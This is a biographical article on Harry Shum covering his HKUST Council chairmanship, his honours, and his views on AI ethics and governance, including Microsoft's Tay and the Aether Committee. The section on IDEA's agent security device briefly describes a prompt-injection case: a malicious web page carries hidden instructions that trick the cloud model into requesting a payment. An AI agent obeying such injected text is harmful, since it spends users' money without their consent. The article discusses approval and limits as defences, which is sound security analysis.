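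Up to 17 Council members come from outside the university. The Chief Executive appoints them, some on the Council's recommendation, and picks the chairman from those with business experience in Hong Kong. The chairman sets the time and place of meetings and presides over them, but cannot hire or dismiss a president alone. Either decision needs three-quarters of a group made up of the outside members and the chairman of Convocation, who also sits on the Council. That is 14 votes when all 18 seats are filled.

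HKUST credits Shum's "visionary leadership" with achievements including Hong Kong's third medical school, a new centre in Shanghai and a robot for China's Chang'E-8 moon mission. The medical school was only partly the Council's decision. HKUST's administration prepared the bid, and the Council oversaw it with help from an advisory group of medical experts that it set up in November 2024. The group included Ip and the Council's vice-chairperson, but not Shum. The Hong Kong government made the final choice, picking HKUST on 18 November 2025 after judging the proposals on ten main criteria, according to its notice *UST to set up medical school* (2025). One of HKUST's advantages was its offer to spend HK$2 billion of its own money on a building.

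After that, the Council made most of the formal decisions. On 9 December 2025 it approved the creation of the School of Medicine, according to HKUST's *Summary of the 149th Council Plenary Session*. In March 2026 it approved the main building contract, a revised budget, the new medical degree and a dedicated committee for the school, according to HKUST's *Summary of the 150th Council Plenary Session*. The founding dean, Li King-chuen, took up his post on 1 June 2026, as the government announced in *HKUST med school dean appointed* (2026). The school expects its first 50 students in 2028. They will start on an interim campus, because the permanent one at Ngau Tam Mei will probably not be ready until 2034 or 2035.

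The Shanghai centre was more clearly a decision of the Council, which approved it on 13 December 2024, according to HKUST's *Summary of the 144th Council Plenary Session*. It opened less than six weeks later, so the plans must have been well advanced before the vote. HKUST says the provost, Guo Yike, oversaw them. The centre lets selected master's students spend a year in Shanghai and helps start-ups turn research into products. At the opening, 11 companies promised to set up operations there and 18 offered internships.

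In both cases Shum chaired the body that gave approval, while Ip, Guo and their staff did much of the work. The Council's summaries list its decisions but not who argued for them, so they are poor evidence of his personal influence. He may well have had considerable influence, especially in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where he has long-standing contacts.

His chairmanships of IDEA and the HKUST Council can also overlap. In July 2022, eight months before he joined the Council, IDEA agreed to train PhD students jointly with HKUST's sister university in Guangzhou, according to HKUST(GZ)'s *IDEA Class”, a joint doctoral training program co-sponsored by HKSTU(GZ) and IDEA*. If a deal with IDEA came before the HKUST Council, Shum would probably have to declare an interest, and the Ordinance would then bar him from voting.

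### Honours

Shum's honours come from engineering academies, professional societies and universities.

| Year | Body | Honour |
|---|---|---|
| By 2018 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Fellow |
| By 2018 | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Fellow |
| 2011 | HKUST | Honorary Fellowship |
| 2017 | US National Academy of Engineering | Foreign member |
| 2017 | University of Hong Kong | Honorary Fellowship |
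| 2018 | Royal Academy of Engineering, UK | International Fellow |
| 2020 | Hong Kong Baptist University | Honorary Doctor of Science |
| 2020 or later | Macau University of Science and Technology | Honorary Doctor of Engineering |

He also received an Asian American Executive of the Year award in 2011. His IEEE and ACM fellowships recognise his contributions to computer vision and computer graphics, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Heung-Yeung (Harry) Shum FREng*. His honorary doctorate from Macau University of Science and Technology must date from 2020 or later, because the university's *Harry Shum Heung Yeung, Doctor of Engineering honoris causa* already describes him as IDEA's founding chairman.

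The US academy elected him in February 2017 as one of 22 new foreign members. Its citation, which Carnegie Mellon quotes, names his research in vision and graphics and his "leadership in industrial research and product development". The research includes his work on panoramas and image-based rendering, and the leadership fits his years running the Beijing lab and Bing's engineering. Microsoft had formed the AI and Research Group less than five months earlier, so the election can hardly have been based on that division's results. The British academy's profile, written while he was still at Microsoft, covers his management jobs at greater length than his research.

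## What he has said about AI ethics, risk and governance

In January 2018, while Shum was running the AI and Research Group, Microsoft published *The Future Computed*, a book about AI and society. He wrote the foreword with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, and their teams wrote the rest. Shum put his name to everything in the foreword, but it doesn't show which ideas were his.

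### "The Future Computed"

In *The Future Computed*, Smith and Shum listed six principles for AI at Microsoft: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. If a bank uses AI to judge loan applications, fairness means the software shouldn't treat one group worse than another, and reliability means it should cope with unusual applications as well as typical ones. The bank has to protect applicants' records and make the service usable for blind applicants. A rejected applicant should be able to find out why, and someone at the bank should answer for mistakes. The list does not rank the principles, so it gives little help when they conflict, for instance when a full explanation would reveal something about other customers.

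Smith and Shum, whose company was selling AI tools and urging others to adopt them, also predicted that the companies and countries that adopted AI quickly and well would gain the most. They reasoned that AI is useful wherever intelligence is useful, so it would raise productivity in nearly every field and bring adopters growth and new jobs. The argument is stronger on growth than on jobs, because a company can adopt AI quickly, earn more and employ fewer people. They partly allowed for this by calling for training and labour market reforms.

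Shum and Smith wrote that Microsoft wanted to give everyone the building blocks of AI, such as computer vision and speech recognition. They thought this was far better than letting a few companies control AI's future. Sharing these tools lets many more people build products, but the company that runs the service can still raise the price or cut off a customer. Shum and Smith also conceded that the people who build AI do not necessarily know best what role it should play in society.

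Their most distinctive conclusion was that, as computers came to behave more like people, engineers would need to learn more about the liberal arts, and liberal arts students more about engineering. XiaoIce is a good example of why, since its team could measure how long a conversation lasted far more easily than how valuable it was to the user.

### Tests before release

Shum was blunter that month when Axios interviewed him and Smith for *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*. Asked how fair the algorithms behind decisions on loans, jobs and parole were, he said they contained "a lot of bias", which came from the data, the model and the training, even without bad intent. He added, "I don't think we today actually have the solution yet."

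A lender's old records may reflect prejudiced decisions by its staff. A model may use a postcode as a stand-in for race. Training usually rewards a model for being right on average, which favours the group that supplies most of the examples.

Shum wanted "shipping criteria", meaning that Microsoft would not release an AI system until it had passed tests for such problems, as it already did for accessibility. He said the company had not yet reached that point. A useful test has to report results for each group separately. For example, a face recognition program could make 9 mistakes on 900 light-skinned faces and 20 on 100 dark-skinned ones. It would be right 97% of the time overall but wrong on one in five dark-skinned faces.

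Fairness is also harder to define than accessibility. If two groups of applicants have different repayment records, a lender that applies one cut-off to everybody will approve them at different rates. It would need different cut-offs to approve them at equal rates. Both rules have defenders, and no program can satisfy both, so someone has to choose between them before it can be tested for fairness.

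In the same interview Shum said that AI was there to "amplify human ingenuity" and that Microsoft did not develop it to replace people, although it could already do some things better than them. His statement describes the developers' intention, but employers decide whether to replace staff. Smith, not Shum, answered the questions about job losses and the shortage of women and minorities among AI developers.

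At a conference in San Francisco on 25 March 2019, Shum said Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to its standard privacy, security and accessibility checks before a product's release, according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019). He told the audience that the industry had already failed to anticipate flaws and harmful uses of AI. He expected the problems to become more complicated as AI got better at reading emotions, holding conversations and producing stories and pictures, and he warned that it could make fake audio, images and video easier to produce and spread.

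He also described how Microsoft had improved its face recognition by adding altered versions of photographs to its databases, with a wider variety of skin colours, eyebrows and lighting. This deals with bias in the data, though a program probably learns less from an altered picture of one person than from a picture of somebody new.

MIT Technology Review, which ran the conference, paraphrased Shum as acknowledging that self-regulation would not be enough. In the quoted remarks, he called these "hard problems that can't be solved with technology alone" and asked for cooperation between universities and industry and for better-informed consumers, but not for a law.

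### Tay and the Aether Committee

Microsoft already knew from its chatbot Tay that its own tests could miss a lot. It launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, after XiaoIce's success in China. Tay imitated users who were being deliberately offensive and began posting inflammatory tweets of its own. Microsoft took it down within a day, according to Fortune (2023).

Peter Lee, a senior executive at Microsoft Research, apologised for Tay's tweets. Microsoft had run stress tests, filters and user studies, but Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Fortune (2016) pointed out that he did not say what the oversight was. Tay shows the main weakness of any checklist, which is that reviewers look for the problems they have thought of.

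Shum was executive vice president for Technology and Research at the time, but no public remark by him on Tay has been found. Kevin Scott, who later took over his duties, said in 2023 that Tay had taught Microsoft to "get really serious" about safety and ethics. A Santa Clara University case study of Microsoft traces the six principles to Tay's failure. That failure may well have contributed, but nearly two years passed between Tay and the book.

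Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, its internal advisory body on AI ethics, in the same year as Tay. The committee brought together specialists in technology, law, ethics and policy, and its working groups studied particular problems. In 2017 one group proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, which needed a special review before release. According to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, a use counts as sensitive if it has a significant probability of:

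- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury
- harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, a job or housing
- restricting someone's human rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression

Software that screens mortgage applications would probably meet the second criterion, while a program that sorts holiday photographs would normally meet none of the criteria. The reviewers examined each case, compared it with earlier decisions and advised the product team. They passed new or difficult cases to the full committee, which could take unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, along with several options and the drawbacks of each. According to Horvitz, some reviews led Microsoft to turn customers down or limit what it would do for them, but he does not name those customers.

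Horvitz, a Microsoft Research director who chaired the committee, names himself and Smith as its founders and does not mention Shum. Shum's responsibilities included Microsoft Research throughout 2016, so he must have known about the committee and may have supported it. But Horvitz's account gives no basis for calling Shum a founder.

When Shum proposed his checklist in 2019, Microsoft had already been reviewing sensitive uses for some time. His proposal would have gone further by making ethics reviews routine for new products.

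Microsoft did move in that direction in 2019, when it created an Office of Responsible AI. The office took over the reviews and worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for product teams. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Standard calls for teams to identify, measure and reduce harms ahead of time. Natasha Crampton, who heads the office, said in a Microsoft interview that the company published the Standard in June 2022. Aether's experts also studied GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot months before their general release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes the office working alongside the privacy, security and accessibility teams, much as Shum had suggested. He had left by early 2020, though, and there is no evidence that his proposal caused the change.

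Goldman, an editor at VentureBeat, reported that outside experts called the 2022 version a good step but said there was more to do. The main objection to self-regulation is that the company writes the rules, judges its own products and can dismiss the people who judge them. In December 2018 the AI Now Institute at New York University, whose members included Microsoft and Google employees, called for strict regulation of face recognition and argued that government agencies needed more power to audit and monitor AI.

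Critics gained a good example in 2023, when Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, whose job was to tie the principles to product design. Neowin reported Microsoft's reply that its Office of Responsible AI was still active. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Microsoft gave up on reviews altogether, but it doesn't address the objection about independence, since Microsoft can shrink that office too.

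### From XiaoIce to Shanghai

Microsoft spun off XiaoIce in July 2020, and Shum became the new company's chairman. At the launch of the chatbot's eighth generation that August, he predicted that AI beings would one day outnumber humans, according to a headline on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. As chairman, he had a commercial interest in the prediction. A company can run millions of copies of one program, so AI beings could outnumber humans without having much power.

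Shum spoke more directly about governance when he moderated a panel on the ethics of new technologies, which the Chinese journal 科技导报 printed as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021). He called the governance of technology a shared human responsibility and said international cooperation was compulsory, whatever the differences between countries. He also remarked that East Asian robots tended to be cute and Western ones more violent.

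He wanted authoritative, forward-looking think tanks, and he wanted the public to understand and take part in decisions about technology. But he put responsibility for governance on the scientific community. He ended with Kant's principle that people are ends and not tools, and added that technology should not be an end in itself either.

Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, gave the panel a reason to doubt that scientists could govern themselves. He said eminent Western scientists could once meet, write a declaration and expect others to follow it, but this no longer worked because the fields had grown so large. Papers on gene editing had risen from 7 in 2012 to 2,750 in 2018, with more than 36,000 authors in 92 countries. In a survey of those authors, 40% had never heard of the 60 or so declarations on the subject, and only 20% had really studied them. Few authors replied, and those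 who did were probably more interested in ethics than the rest, so overall awareness may be even lower. Shum's hope for more discussion and consensus depends on reaching such researchers.

Shum discussed governance again in July 2025, when he interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He stressed that China and the United States should keep talking to understand each other, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025). China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) presents the two men as agreeing on the need for more cooperation and the value of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

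Schmidt gave the more specific warnings. He said the hardest problem was agreeing on who sets the limits on AI's use, according to the organisers' release, WAIC (2025). He also wanted countries to settle whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own, according to Yicai's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025). Shum was asking the questions, and his choice of guest does not show that he shares these views.

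As chairman of the HKUST Council, Shum spoke about "people-centered" technological progress at a Hong Kong innovation forum in 2026. In the remarks that HKUST published, he talked mostly about talent, research and business, and did not mention any particular risk.

### Five thousand people

In his keynote at IDEA's conference on 24 November 2026, Shum said that AI's advances in mathematics, programming and video over the past year had shaken him. He was struck more by an observation from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that about a billion people have used large language models, about 20 million have used them for work such as mathematics and programming, and there may be only 5,000 at the frontier.

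Reports describe those 5,000 people differently. 智东西 wrote that they have access to the most advanced models, while 网易 wrote that they truly understand how powerful frontier AI is. The difference matters because a company could widen access by releasing a model, but understanding it takes time and practice. Shum said he might not be one of the 5,000 himself.

The figure is Karpathy's, and neither report gives a count to support it. Even if it is ten times too low, only one in 20,000 users would be in the group. Shum also described meeting a young Chinese researcher at a large Silicon Valley company who spent more than $1 million a month on computing for problems in quantum computing. So cost can keep people out even when a model is open to everyone. In 2018 he and Smith hoped to avoid an AI industry controlled by a few companies, and the situation he describes is uncomfortably close to that.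 He proposes no remedy in either report.

Instead he looked for openings elsewhere, under the slogan "Rethink Computer Science". He argues that new ways of using computers, first graphical interfaces, then web search, then recommendations, each gave rise to new technologies and businesses. Now people can tell a computer what they want, which changes applications. The underlying software also has to do different things, because AI increasingly writes the code. Computer scientists built that software over seven or eight decades for human programmers, so Shum thinks programming languages and security are worth redesigning from scratch.

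One objection to a new language is that AI models already write the old ones well and have been trained on enormous amounts of code in them. But new languages used to fail mainly because millions of programmers would not learn them, and a model can learn one much more easily. IDEA's tests of MoonBit give this some support. Shum hopes that a Chinese team will create the defining language of the agent era, as Java was for the internet and Python for big data, and IDEA would benefit if that language were MoonBit.

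He was more cautious about robots. He said AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the robots it controls are still clumsy at folding a quilt, partly because robot models have less training data than GPT-2 had in 2019. Another problem is the hand, which Shum called "humanity's last dignity" in the face of AI. A human hand can move in 27 independent ways, and a robot hand also has to be strong, durable, sensitive, cheap and easy to repair.

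At the same conference, the entrepreneur Yao Song described an experiment suggesting that hands are only part of the difficulty. His team used an existing model, π0.5, to control the robot's movements and added GPT-6 Astra to plan and supervise. The success rate on a complex task rose from 11% to 92.63%, mostly because of better planning, but each frame took 32 seconds to process and one test cost $140,000. For now, high costs and slow processing may protect manual jobs as much as human dexterity does.

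### Keeping passwords away from the cloud

The conference also included a security device for AI agents, which Wang Jiaping's team at IDEA built. 智东西 calls it both Secure Harness Body and Secure Harness Portal. The device continues an idea Shum presented in 2022, a data-protection chip called a secure processing unit.

An agent needs both a language model and a harness, the software that organises the steps of a task, operates tools such as a web browser and checks the results. An agent asked to apply for jobs reads and edits a CV, searches for vacancies and submits forms. In the process, the applicant's phone number, identity number and work history may pass through several companies' systems.

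IDEA's device moves the sensitive parts of this work onto hardware the user owns. When the user submits a document such as a medical record, a small AI model on the device first removes private details the task does not need. The device then sends the rest to a large model in the cloud, which does the difficult reasoning. When the task requires a browser or a phone, the device operates it locally, so the passwords stay with the user. The prototype uses three main chips, and its materials cost less than 1,000 yuan.

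The filter is the difficult part because a doctor's letter may need to include a patient's age, rare illness and home town to be useful, and together these can identify the patient even without a name. The small model has to remove enough to keep private information from leaking, but not so much that the answer gets worse. Neither report of the conference gives an error rate.

Keeping a password secret also does not stop an agent from misusing it. A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions that trick the cloud model into asking for a payment, and the device could then log in and make it. To prevent that, the device would need to limit what the agent may do or require the user to approve important actions. Wang argues that people will give agents more data and authority once they trust them, which makes such limits more important.

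### Loss of control and extinction

Shum has made no known public statement about AI escaping human control, the risk of human extinction or a pause in AI development. He is also not known to have commented on any open letter about these subjects, though he could have signed one without attracting attention, since news reports usually name only a few signatories. The lack of known statements is not evidence that he dismisses these risks or that he privately worries about them.
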